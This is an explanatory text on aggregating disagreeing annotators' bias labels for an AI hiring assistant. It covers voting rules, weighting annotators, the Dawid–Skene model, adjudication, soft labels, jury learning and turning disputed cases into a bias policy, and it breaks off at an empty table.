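The five members of the hiring team labelled six replies. The table shows which replies four simple rules would flag as biased.

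| Rule | Replies flagged |
|---|---|
| Unanimity: everyone must object | A |
| Majority: at least three of the five must object | A, D, E |
| Weighted majority: the user's vote counts three times | A, C, D, E |
| Single objection: one person is enough | A, C, D, E, F |

The weighted rule has seven votes, so a reply needs four to be flagged. Reply C, which uses "he" for an unnamed engineer, is flagged with three votes from the user and one from the requirements engineer. Reply F, the true statement that 80% of applicants are men, gets only the user's three votes.

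Each rule trades missed biases against false alarms, which are unbiased outputs flagged as biased. If each annotator correctly labels 70% of biased outputs and 70% of unbiased outputs, and their mistakes are independent, the simple rules would make these errors.

| Rule | Biased outputs missed | Unbiased outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 83% | 0.2% |
| Majority | 16% | 16% |
| Single objection | 0.2% | 83% |

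Flagging an output makes sense when the expected cost of missing a bias is higher than the expected cost of a false alarm:

P × (cost of a miss) > (1 − P) × (cost of a false alarm)

where P is the probability that the output is biased. If half of all outputs are biased, P is about 7% after one objection and four votes the other way. A team that flags such an output is acting as if a miss were at least 13 times as costly as a false alarm. With four objections P is 93%, and unanimity still lets the output through, which makes sense only if a false alarm is at least 13 times as costly as a miss. Majority voting suits a team for which the two costs are similar.

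How much each kind of mistake matters depends on what happens to a flagged output. If a colleague spends five minutes checking it, a false alarm does little harm and a single objection may be enough. If the assistant refuses to answer the applicant because of the flag, the team might want a majority. It could also use both rules, sending a reply to review after one objection and blocking it if a majority objects. The share of biased outputs matters too. If only one output in ten is biased, an output with a lone objection has less than a 1% chance of being biased, and reviewing every such output could be a poor use of time.

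### When a majority is likely to be right

The best-known argument for majority voting is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses between two answers, one of which is correct. If the members judge independently and each has the same probability of being right, above one half, then a majority is more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. (The theorem assumes an odd number of members, to avoid ties.)

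For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

If each is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 0.32, and a larger panel does even worse.

| Each annotator is right | Majority of 5 is right | Majority of 25 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 84% | 98% |
| 40% of the time | 32% | 15% |

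An annotator who is right 90% of the time overall could still be right less than half the time about a subtle kind of bias. Adding similar annotators would make the majority label more likely to be wrong on outputs of that kind.

Independence is also harder to achieve than it looks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that annotators who never speak to each other can still make the same mistakes because they see the same evidence, share the same concepts or work under the same conditions.

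Suppose five outputs in six are straightforward, and annotators are right about them 80% of the time. The sixth is misleading, and they are right about it only 20% of the time. Each annotator is still right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is right 79% of the time, instead of the 84% expected if every output were equally difficult. Even a very large panel would be right only 83% of the time, because it would get nearly all the misleading outputs wrong.

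The theorem also requires a correct answer that exists before anyone votes. A bias policy can supply one if its wording settles the case. If the team asked for personal opinions, or the policy does not cover the reply, the theorem gives no reason to think the majority is more accurate than the minority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about elections, where voters may be answering different questions, such as who would best serve the public and who would best satisfy citizens' preferences.

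### Giving accurate annotators more weight

Condorcet's theorem treats all annotators as equally accurate. If a team knows that some are more accurate than others, it can do better than one person, one vote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Social Choice Theory*, the weights that give the best chance of a correct decision are proportional to

log(p / (1 − p))

where p is the probability that the person is right. With natural logarithms, the weight is 0.41 for an annotator who is right 60% of the time, 0.85 at 70% and 2.20 at 90%. Somebody who is right half the time gets no weight, because their labels are no better than a coin toss.

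Suppose three annotators with 60% accuracy label a reply as biased, and two with 90% accuracy label it as not biased. A simple majority would flag it. But if the reply were biased, three fairly unreliable people would have to be right and two reliable people wrong. If bias and its absence were equally likely beforehand, the odds of bias are now

(0.6 / 0.4)³ × (0.1 / 0.9)² = 3.375 / 81 = 0.042

That is a probability of about 4%. In fact, one annotator with 90% accuracy outweighs five with 60%.

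By the same formula, if the other four are right 70% of the time, the user would have to be right about 93% of the time to deserve three votes on accuracy alone. A team might have other reasons for giving users more say, such as what they stand to lose from a biased reply, but those reasons concern fairness and don't make the user's label more likely to be correct.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

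Teams rarely know how accurate their annotators are, because that would require knowing the correct labels. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a way to estimate the annotators' accuracy and the correct labels together. Its example is patient records, in which doctors may record different answers and nobody knows which is true.

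The model has three unknowns: the true label of each output, the share of outputs with each true label, and each annotator's error rates. For bias labels, every annotator has two error rates, one for missing bias and one for false alarms. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, sets out the method as a loop. Applied to bias, it goes like this:

1. Make a first guess at the true labels, for example by majority vote.
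2. Compare each annotator's labels with the guess to estimate their error rates.
3. Use the error rates to work out a new probability that each output is biased.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

Step 3 calculates a score for each possible answer. The score for "biased" is the share of outputs that are biased, multiplied by the rate at which each annotator gives biased outputs the label they gave this one. The score for "not biased" is calculated the same way, using the share and rates for unbiased outputs.

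*The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, by Passonneau and Carpenter, gives an example with two categories, which could be "biased" and "not biased". In this example, only 20% of outputs are biased. The table shows how often each of three annotators would label an output as biased.

| Annotator | If it is biased | If it is not biased | Label given |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Biased |
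| Second | 65% | 30% | Biased |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Not biased |

The score for "biased" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975, and the score for "not biased" is 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768. The probability of bias is therefore 0.00975 / (0.00975 + 0.0768), or 11%, although two of the three annotators voted for it. The low share of biased outputs is part of the reason, but if the two categories were equally common, the probability of bias would be 34%, still below half.

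With separate error rates for each category, a team can use labels from annotators who strongly favor one label. If an annotator calls nearly everything biased, another "biased" label from them gives little information, but their rare "not biased" may be good evidence. An annotator who labels 90% of outputs as biased regardless of content gives no information with either label, so their labels don't affect the verdict.

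*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the model when annotators have different patterns of error, which is when it does better than majority voting. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which allows some items to be harder than others. The probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 would be right 88% of the time on an item with β = 1 but only 55% of the time on one with β = 0.1. A split over a hard item then does less damage to the annotators' estimated ability.

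### How the model can penalise people who notice more

The calculation estimates accuracy from patterns of agreement, without independent evidence of who is right. Annotators who often disagree with the others therefore tend to look inaccurate, whatever the reason for their disagreement.

The hiring team's labels illustrate one possible outcome. To keep the arithmetic short, we give each annotator a single accuracy figure, assume that half of all outputs are biased, and start from the majority verdict that A, D and E are biased.

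| Annotator | Estimated accuracy, first round | Estimated accuracy, final |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements engineer | 83% | 50% |
| Developer | 67% | 100% |
| Data scientist | 83% | 83% |
| User | 67% | 33% |
| Client | 83% | 83% |

After the first round, replies D and E each have an 83% probability of being biased. Over the next four rounds that probability falls to 76%, 69%, 58% and 42%, and it keeps falling towards zero. The loop ends with only reply A flagged, which matches the developer's list.

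The requirements engineer and the user were outvoted on reply C, so their labels lose some weight. They are also the only two who objected to both D and E, so the verdicts on those replies become less certain. That makes the developer, who objected to neither, look more accurate, and the next round shifts the weights further in the same direction. By the end, the user's estimated accuracy is below 50%, so an objection from the user counts as evidence that a reply is unbiased.

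Six replies are far too few for this method, and with hundreds the estimates would depend much less on any one vote. But more replies would not help if the same people kept noticing something the others missed. *Are we chasing ghosts?* gives the example of coded language that only members of the targeted minority recognise. If one annotator in five belongs to that group, a majority vote will miss the harm every time. The Dawid–Skene model may also estimate that this annotator often raises false alarms, and then give their later objections less weight.

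Ivey and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation with 150 artificial annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group, and 500 items with five labels each. On some items the two groups had different true opinions. As the share of these items rose, majority voting, the Dawid–Skene model and three related models continued to recover the majority's opinion but became steadily worse at recovering the minority's. One of the related models also estimated the annotators' competence much less accurately than a model that took groups into account (its estimates had a correlation of 0.58 with their real competence, compared with 0.81 for the other model). A team that relied on such estimates could mistake good annotators who disagreed for poor ones.

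The group-aware model, NUTMEG, gives each group its own label. When the minority made up 30% of the pool, five labels per item were enough to recover its opinions with 92% accuracy. When it made up 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to match that accuracy. If the groups' labels differ, the team still has to choose between them or find a rule that combines them into a single verdict.

The Dawid–Skene model can also go wrong because it assumes that, once the true label is fixed, knowing one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality that has proved very useful. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that if too many annotators deliberately give wrong answers, the model cannot identify the true labels.

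If the user labels all the control items, which are clear cases, correctly, a low score from the model probably reflects a difference of view. That gives the team a reason to read the user's objections, but it doesn't settle the verdict, because clear cases can't show who is right about subtle ones.

### When a rule has more than one condition

Many bias policies have several conditions. Suppose the hiring team's policy says a reply is biased if it contains a stereotype and targets a particular group. Three annotators judge a reply.

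| Annotator | Stereotype? | Targets a group? | Biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second | Yes | No | No |
| Third | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every annotator has applied the rule correctly, yet the majority says that the reply meets both conditions and also that it is not biased, which contradicts the policy. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox because it first drew attention in courts with several judges. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) retells the standard example, in which three judges must decide whether there was a valid contract and whether the defendant broke it.

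The reply counts as biased if the team counts votes on each condition and applies the rule to the results, but not if it counts only the final verdicts. The two methods can disagree even when the final verdicts are unanimous. List and Pettit describe three employees who must decide whether to give up a pay rise for a safety device. Each of the three conditions gets two votes in favour, but each employee rejects a different one, so all three oppose the sacrifice. A team that votes on each condition of a three-condition bias policy could likewise flag a reply that none of its annotators considered biased.

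The effect reverses when "or" replaces "and". Suppose a reply is biased if it contains a stereotype or treats groups unequally. One annotator finds only a stereotype, another finds only unequal treatment, and the third finds neither. Two of the three call the reply biased, but neither condition has a majority.

The choice affects how much bias the team finds. Suppose the team uses the "and" rule, and each of three annotators independently judges each condition correctly 70% of the time.

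| The reply really meets | Flagged if the team counts conditions | Flagged if it counts verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions | 61% | 49% |
| One condition | 17% | 11% |
| Neither | 5% | 2% |

Counting conditions catches more biased replies but also produces more false alarms. It gives the team a verdict that it can justify by its own policy. But the verdict can go against most of the people who read the reply, which may be hard to defend if they all understood the rule. The team should choose a method before it sees the votes, so that whoever counts them can't pick the result.

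A cleverer way of counting would not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that no method can meet all of the following requirements whenever the issues are linked in this way:

- It works for any combination of consistent individual judgments.
- It gives every person equal influence.
- It treats every question alike, so that the group's answer to each depends only on people's answers to that question.
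- It always produces a complete and consistent set of group judgments.

Groups avoid contradictions by giving up one of these. Counting votes on the conditions gives up the third, since votes on the verdict no longer matter. Discussion may bring people's views close enough to prevent the contradictions. An odd number of people will avoid them if they can be lined up so that, on every question, those who say yes are all at one end. Annotators who differ only in how strict they are would line up this way, but the studies of Arabic comments and everyday categories suggest that people often use different criteria as well. The remaining option is to give one person the final say, perhaps only when the votes conflict, and let the others appeal.

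### Adjudication and what it costs

In adjudication, one person or a panel has the final say on disputed cases. Unlike a vote count, this allows the decision to depend on the annotators' reasons, so one annotator with a good reason can prevail over the majority.

Teams often resolve conflicting labels in stages. In *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments about an uprising in Bangladesh, two annotators labelled each comment. If they disagreed, a senior colleague reviewed the comment, and a small panel handled the hardest cases. The researchers kept the original labels, the annotators' confidence and the final decision so that others could examine the disagreements later.

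An adjudicator can choose one of the existing labels or give a different one. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior blood specialist had both options and saw two annotators' answers side by side, with their evidence and comments. If only one annotator had answered, the specialist still checked that answer. The specialist also recorded the type of each disagreement.

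In another version, the annotators settle their disagreements themselves. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled texts independently and then discussed the ones they disagreed about. Counting their votes would have produced a tie on each of these texts, but discussion resolved nearly all of them. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from "no contradiction" to "contradiction", which suggests that one expert had often noticed a problem the other had missed.

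In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested adjudication on a larger scale. Annotators, including medical professionals, students and AI researchers, looked for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. Adjudicators then reviewed 834 passages, and on nearly all of them the annotators had disagreed with one another or with a language model. A typical annotator had found only 21% of what the medical adjudicators judged to be errors, so a majority vote would probably have missed most of the rest.

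The adjudicators did not always agree either. Two medical experts reviewing the same passage reached the same decision 81% of the time, and two professional fact-checkers did so 67% of the time. Chance-corrected agreement was close to zero among the medical experts, partly because they called nearly every passage an error. Someone had already questioned these passages, so the figures don't show how often adjudicators would agree about ordinary text. But they disagreed often enough that a single adjudicator's decision should not be treated as the truth. Bias may be even harder to adjudicate, because a fact-checker can't look up whether reply D is patronising the way they can look up a drug dose.

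Comments from annotators may also sway an adjudicator. Some of the medical experts first saw no error in a passage, then found one after reading the comments. They may have learned something, or a persuasive but mistaken comment may have misled them. Cecil and Freedman had the experts record a judgment before reading the comments and revise it afterwards, which at least shows when the comments changed a judgment. The hiring team could do the same.

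Adjudicators can also differ in which mistakes they prefer to risk. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, even the most senior graders of eye photographs ranged from those who rarely raised false alarms but missed more disease to those who did the opposite. Choosing an adjudicator can therefore be much like choosing between a rule that requires unanimity and one that acts on a single objection, without anyone having discussed the trade-off.

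Regular meetings can make judgments more alike. In *Intergrader Agreement on Qualitative and Quantitative Assessment of Diabetic Retinopathy Severity*, a senior specialist settled two graders' disagreements every week. After eight meetings, the graders' agreement on disease severity in 50 eyes had a kappa of about 0.9, but their agreement on how much of the retina had lost its blood supply remained only moderate.

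All this takes skilled people's time. Seven of the ten practitioners whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed said that cost and time kept them from using expert annotators regularly. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 people recorded how 41 research papers described their labelling. At least two people read each paper, discussed their differences and called in a third when they could not agree. The work covered 72 labelling tasks and cost about €6,300 in staff time, or nearly €90 per task. The researchers then used a language model to examine 2,667 tasks in other papers. For many of these tasks, the papers did not report whether or how anyone had adjudicated disagreements, so typical costs are hard to establish.

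Graders in the eye study took a median of 2.6 hours to judge 80 eyes, or about two minutes each. In the earlier example with 10,000 outputs, three annotators would split on 3,660. At the graders' speed, one adjudicator would need roughly 122 hours to judge these, and a panel of three would need three times as many person-hours before any discussion. If the team first collected two more labels for each of these outputs and sent on only the three-to-two votes, about 1,710 cases would remain, or 57 hours for one adjudicator. Because the team would also have to pay for the 7,320 extra labels, this saves money only if the adjudicator's time costs much more than the annotators'.

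## What is gained by keeping the conflicting labels?

Every method of combining labels loses some information. Once the hiring team records reply D as "biased", nobody who uses the record can see that two of the five annotators disagreed. The loss matters most when the team trains a classifier to label thousands of new replies, because a classifier that learns from verdicts treats a three-to-two vote like a unanimous one.

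*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that verdicts from different panels can also contradict each other. For example, a narrow majority of one panel may object to "he" for an unnamed engineer, while a narrow majority of another accepts it in a similar reply. Every annotator may have been consistent, but the classifier is trained on opposite verdicts about the same wording.

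Researchers have tried to avoid these problems by training on the individual labels. A system can learn to predict what share of annotators would object, how each annotator would vote, or how a panel chosen by the developer would vote.

### Soft labels

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose each answer. For reply D, the label is 60% "biased" and 40% "not biased". The classifier predicts these shares from the text.

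During training, a classifier adjusts itself to reduce a number called the loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the target. If q is the predicted probability of "biased", the usual loss for a three-to-two vote is

loss = −(0.6 ln q + 0.4 ln(1 − q))

If the team trains on the majority verdict instead, the loss is just −ln q.

| Predicted probability of "biased" | Loss with the majority verdict | Loss with the soft label |
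|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With the majority verdict, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 100%, so training pushes the classifier towards certainty about a case that divided the team. The loss with the soft label is lowest at 60% and rises steeply above that. Its minimum is 0.67, which is the entropy of the vote (the 0.97 bits calculated earlier, converted to nats).

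Xu and Jurgens describe a 2021 variant by Fornaciari and colleagues in which a classifier learns to predict both the single verdict and the soft label. Predicting the soft label as well makes the classifier less overconfident about ambiguous texts.

Like entropy, soft labels don't show who disagreed, and they are rough when panels are small.

### A separate predictor for each annotator

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues kept each annotator's labels separate and built a system that predicts the label each annotator would give a text. The predictors share a language model that turns the text into numbers, but each has its own small final layer, trained only on the texts its annotator labelled. If a team needs a single verdict, it can count the predicted labels as votes.

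They tested the system on 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, which 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table compares it with a classifier trained on majority labels and with 18 separate classifiers. Precision is the share of flagged posts that the majority labelled hateful, recall is the share of those hateful posts that the system flagged, and F1 combines the two.

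| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 49.5 | 68.8 | 57.3 |
| One predictor per annotator, shared language model | 59.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| One separate classifier per annotator | 64.0 | 46.1 | 53.5 |

The shared system had the best F1 and took about 9% longer to train than the majority classifier. But it missed 40% of the hateful posts, while the majority classifier missed 31%, so a team that worries more about missed bias than false alarms might prefer the majority classifier. The scores also measure agreement with the majority, so they are a poor guide to whether the shared system serves the minority any better.

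Results on a second dataset, of emotions in Reddit posts, were mixed. The shared system beat the majority classifier on two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators who had each given more than 1,000 labels, it beat the classifier on four, though the ranges of scores still overlapped. On HateXplain's disputed posts, a similar approach did worse than training on majority labels.

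Predicting each annotator's vote helped more clearly with spotting disputes. When the predicted votes were divided, the real annotators tended to be divided too, and this split was a more accurate sign of disagreement than an ordinary classifier's confidence. However, a program trained to predict only the amount of disagreement did about as well (its predictions correlated at 0.47 with the real disagreement). A team that only wants to find contested outputs may not need to model each annotator.

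A newer approach is to model groups of annotators who tend to agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports that this gave better results than training on majority labels or modelling each annotator separately, and required training fewer models than the latter. Grouping also gives each model more labels to learn from, which should help when most annotators have labelled only a few texts.

### Choosing a jury

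*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) goes further by letting the developer decide whose predicted votes count. The developer gives the system a text and a description of a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws twelve matching annotators from its training data, predicts how each would label the text, and combines their predictions. It repeats this process many times with other annotators who fit the description. It outputs the median jury's verdict, the individual votes, and the share of juries that reached each verdict.

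Suppose the system predicts that 70% of the women and 30% of the men in its data would call reply D biased. A jury of six women and six men would then split evenly on average. With seven women and five men, the average would be 6.4 votes for "biased", so replacing a single juror could change the verdict. The system can search for the smallest change to the jury that would change the verdict, which shows developers how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury. Developers can also vary the jury with the subject, for example by adding women when a text is about women.

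Gordon and colleagues trained the system on 107,620 social media comments that 17,280 people had rated for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of how the same people would rate new comments were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. A version whose only information about each person was their demographic groups was off by 0.81, so most of the improvement came from using the individual's ratings of other comments.

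The standard classifier was much less accurate for some groups than for others. Its average error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and the jury system reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

The researchers also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries, and could analyse the choices of 16. These juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White members in the training data and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. They reached a different verdict from the standard classifier on 14% of comments. Some of that difference may come from more accurate predictions rather than the choice of jurors, because the comparison changed both. The difference also doesn't mean that the juries' verdicts were better.

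### Scoring a system when there is no single right label

A system that predicts disagreement needs a different kind of test, since there may be no correct label to compare it with. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest Learning with Disagreements competition, which scored systems in two ways. One score compared the predicted share of annotators choosing each label with the actual share. The other compared the label predicted for each annotator with the label that person gave.

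For yes-or-no questions, the first score was the Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between the predicted and actual shares. If the system predicts 70% "biased" for reply D and the actual share is 60%, the gap is 0.1 for each answer and the distance is 0.2. Scores range from 0 for a perfect prediction to 2 for the worst possible one.

The second score was the error rate, the share of annotators whose label the system got wrong. The two scores can differ sharply. Suppose the system predicts that the requirements engineer, the developer and the data scientist will object to reply D, but the people who object are the requirements engineer, the user and the client. The predicted share of objectors, three out of five, is right, so the distance is 0. But the system is wrong about four of the five people, so the error rate is 80%.

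The organisers scored predicted ratings with the Wasserstein distance because ratings need a measure that treats near misses as smaller errors. This distance is the amount of probability that has to move, multiplied by how far it moves along the scale. In one of their examples, four people rated the sarcasm of a reply as 1, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 6. A system that predicted 1 for everyone would score 0.75, and one that predicted 6 for everyone would score 4.25. Scores from different scales are not comparable because the largest possible distance depends on the scale.

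Small panels also limit how well any system can score. Suppose half of all users would call a reply biased, and a system correctly predicts 50%. A random panel of five can't split evenly, and the share who call the reply biased will differ from 50% by about 19 points on average. The correct prediction would therefore get an average Manhattan distance of 0.375. The best system in the competition scored 0.42 on irony, where posts had about five labels each, and some of that error probably comes from the small panels rather than the system.

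### What the 2025 competition found

Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four tasks, none of which was about bias. They had to predict whether people would find a reply ironic, how sarcastic they would find it, whether two questions meant the same thing, and whether one statement followed from another.

The table shows the average error in predicting individual annotators' labels. For irony and inference, this is the error rate, and for the two rating tasks, it is the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings, as a percentage of the scale.

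| Task | Annotators in the pool | Always guessing the most common answer | Best system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 31.6% | 28.9% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 23.9% | 15.6% |
| Same meaning | 4 | 36.2% | 8.0% |
| Inference | 4 | 34.5% | 12.4% |

The systems did best on the two tasks with only four annotators, who each labelled the whole dataset and explained their answers in writing. On irony, only the winning team did significantly better than the simple guess. Leonardelli and colleagues suspect that irony was harder because it had many annotators, but the sarcasm task had even more and showed a clear gain.

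The top two teams overall gave a language model examples of how each annotator had labelled other texts. For the winners, these examples produced large gains, while adding the annotators' demographic details made almost no difference. The runners-up's paper, *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025), also found that combining the predictions for individual annotators gave competitive soft labels. Demographic details, particularly nationality and ethnicity, helped some of the smaller models. So if the hiring team wanted to predict how its user would judge a new reply, the user's earlier labels would probably be more useful than the user's age and gender.

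These results come from a direct comparison with real people, but every annotator in the test also appeared in the training data. The competition therefore did not test whether a system can predict the labels of someone absent from that data, which a team with nobody from an affected group would need it to do.

### Predicting which outputs will divide people

Predicting how much people will disagree is easier than predicting who will give which rating, but programs do it only moderately well. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* tested whether small models could predict the amount of disagreement from the text alone, using ratings of offensive language, hate speech and toxicity. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was about 0.3 to 0.45.

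The models did worst on texts that split people into opposing camps. The study measures this with an index:

opposition = 2 × min(low, high) × (1 − middle)

where "low", "middle" and "high" are the shares of annotators who chose each part of the scale. The index is 0 if nobody chose one of the two ends, and 1 if half the annotators chose each end. For texts near 1, the models predicted only about 0.4. Such texts were rare in the training data, and part of the cause may lie in the annotators' beliefs and experiences, which no program can read from the text.

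Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, trained larger language models to give a label, a reason and a confidence close to the share of annotators who chose that label. Part of the training reward depends on how small the gap is between the confidence and that share. After a three-to-two vote for "offensive", a model that answered "offensive" with 60% confidence would get the full 1 for this part of the reward, and one that was 95% confident would get 0.65.

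They tested the method on sarcasm, sentiment and offensiveness. For one of their two models, the average gap between the model's confidence in a label and the share of people who chose it was 0.22 after ordinary training on majority labels and 0.15 after the new method. A simpler version, which added reasons and confidence to the ordinary training examples, had already reduced the gap to 0.16. Accuracy did not fall, although the researchers still measured it against the majority label.

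The skill did not transfer reliably to new tasks. A model trained on sarcasm and tested on offensiveness had a smaller gap than the untrained model (0.23 against 0.27), but its correlation with human disagreement was slightly lower (0.53 against 0.58). A team that wants a model's confidence about bias to reflect human disagreement would probably first have to collect several labels per output for its own kind of bias.

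### Can a language model stand in for missing annotators?

A company with no disabled annotators might ask a language model to judge replies as a disabled person would. Testing this would require researchers to compare the model's answers with those of disabled people who judged the same replies. The studies that come closest leave out part of that comparison.

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with human annotators on four datasets, two about toxicity, one about offensiveness and one about politeness. The spread of the human labels was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a given annotator. The annotator's gender, race and education mattered much less, and the direction of their effects varied. For example, the models agreed more often with white annotators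 about offensiveness and politeness, but more often with non-white annotators in one of the toxicity datasets.

The effect of spread is partly arithmetic, because if five people vote three to two, a single label can match at most three of them, however good the model is. The small demographic differences are more informative, but Brown and colleagues' data don't fully support their conclusion that under-representation is not a substantial concern. They divided people into white and non-white, which can hide differences among non-white people. In the jury study, the standard classifier was much less accurate for Black annotators than for Asian annotators, and combining the two groups would have hidden this difference.

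Brown and colleagues also did not ask the models to imitate anyone, but they cite earlier studies that did, with mixed results. In one, describing a person to the model made its labels more accurate, although such descriptions accounted for less than 10% of the variation in people's labels. In another, simulated people had less varied political opinions than the real population. A simulated group could therefore give a reasonable average but understate how much real people disagree.

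A model can pass a test for replacing human annotators without representing the minority view among them. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes simulations of ten annotators split into two groups with different views. When one group was larger, a model that followed it could pass even if it made somewhat more mistakes than the annotators. A model that followed the smaller group disagreed with most of the annotators, which counted against it. If the hiring team tested a model against its current annotators, a pass would be little evidence that the model represents people missing from the panel.

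*The "10th Juror"* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses simulated viewpoints to find bias in Dutch government documents. The system first looks up relevant laws and guidance. Nine simulated jurors then examine each sentence, each concentrating on one subject, such as disability, migration or religion. If the sentence seems to affect a group that none of them covers, the system creates another juror. A rule clears low-risk sentences, and a simulated judge reads the jurors' reports on the rest and gives a verdict. For example, the jurors object when an official's note treats an applicant's poor Dutch as a sign of likely deception, but they accept a plain income limit for housing benefit.

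The system's F1 score against expert labels was 0.880, compared with 0.812 for the best conventional classifier. A single prompt that asked the same language model to do all the steps at once also scored 0.812, so separating the steps helped. Miao and colleagues tested the extra juror by removing each of the nine in turn. The system's first guess at the missing subject was right 85% of the time.

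But the researchers do not compare the jurors with real members of the groups. The scores show that the system often agrees with experts, which is useful, but they don't show that the disability juror objects to what disabled people would. The system also doesn't preserve disagreement in its verdicts, because it is trained on a single label per sentence and produces a single label. It is closer to a checklist of subjects than to a panel of people. Miao and colleagues say that qualified people must review its findings and that affected communities should help revise its standards.

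### Using the labels that a team has kept

The hiring team has far too few labels to train any of these systems, but it can keep a table of who gave which label and why. The table takes almost no work to maintain, and it lets the team change its rule for combining labels without relabeling the replies.

A team with more data can send contested outputs to human reviewers, starting with those on which the predicted votes are most divided. In the Gab study, predicted votes were much more divided when the system's verdict was wrong than when it was right (an average variance of 0.170 against 0.049, where an even split gives 0.25). Reviewers would still need to check a random sample of the rest, because the system was sometimes wrong even when the predicted votes showed little disagreement.

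Keeping the labels also lets a team report results by group. If half the annotators object to reply D, it could be that half the women and half the men object, or that most women do and most men do not. Group figures are imprecise when the groups are small. If seven of ten women object, the share among women in general could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. When a group has only one or two members on the panel, it is more honest to report what they said than to give a percentage.

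The team must still decide whether the assistant should show applicants reply D, and a prediction that 60% of people would object doesn't settle that. If the team withholds replies when predicted objections reach 50%, it is using a majority vote again. Choosing a jury with more women gives women's votes more weight. The team can avoid some of these choices by changing the reply, for instance by offering advice on flexible hours only to applicants who ask. It can't do that with reply E, because the client needs one ranking and the team must decide whether career gaps lower an applicant's place in it.

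## How do teams turn disputed cases into a bias policy?

Once the hiring team has decided how the assistant should treat career gaps, the team can write the decision down as a rule. New annotators, and any model that labels replies, can then apply the rule without needing the discussion behind it.

Teams usually arrive at such a rule by going back and forth between cases and wording:

1. Several people label the same outputs without seeing one another's answers.
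2. The team picks out the outputs that divided them, plus a sample of those that did not.
3. It works out whether each dispute comes from an error, a missing fact, the wording of the rule or a difference in values.
4. The members discuss the remaining cases and say how the system ought to handle each one, whatever the current rule says.
5. Somebody amends the rule or adds an example.
6. Everyone relabels the old cases under the new wording, along with some cases that nobody has discussed.

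If the relabelling produces new disputes, the team goes round again.

### Reply D, before and after

In reply D, the assistant gives a woman advice she did not ask for about flexible hours. Suppose the team's only rule on stereotypes is "A reply is biased if it states or assumes a stereotype." The requirements engineer, the user and the client label D as biased because they think the advice assumes that women look after children. The developer and the data scientist point out that the reply makes no claim about women. Both readings of "assumes" are careful, so the rule's wording is at least part of the reason they disagree.

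The team also doesn't know whether men get the same advice. The data scientist writes 100 pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex, and finds that the assistant offers the advice to 31 of the women and 4 of the men. (These figures, like the rest of the example, are invented.) The data scientist now labels D as biased. The developer still thinks useful advice does no harm, but would be happy for the assistant to mention flexible hours only to people who bring them up. The other four want the same thing, so the team can write a rule that all five accept.

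The first draft reads: "A reply is biased if it states a stereotype, or if it gives advice that someone from another group would not get." When the team relabels the old cases, reply C, which uses "he" for an unnamed engineer, no longer counts as biased, because it states no stereotype and gives no advice. Nobody meant to change the rule on pronouns, so the team puts "assumes" back in the definition.

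A new case reveals another mistake in the draft. An applicant mentions using a wheelchair, and the assistant describes the step-free entrance. The reply counts as biased under the draft because someone who does not use a wheelchair would not get this advice. All five annotators think the reply is helpful, so they add an exception.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
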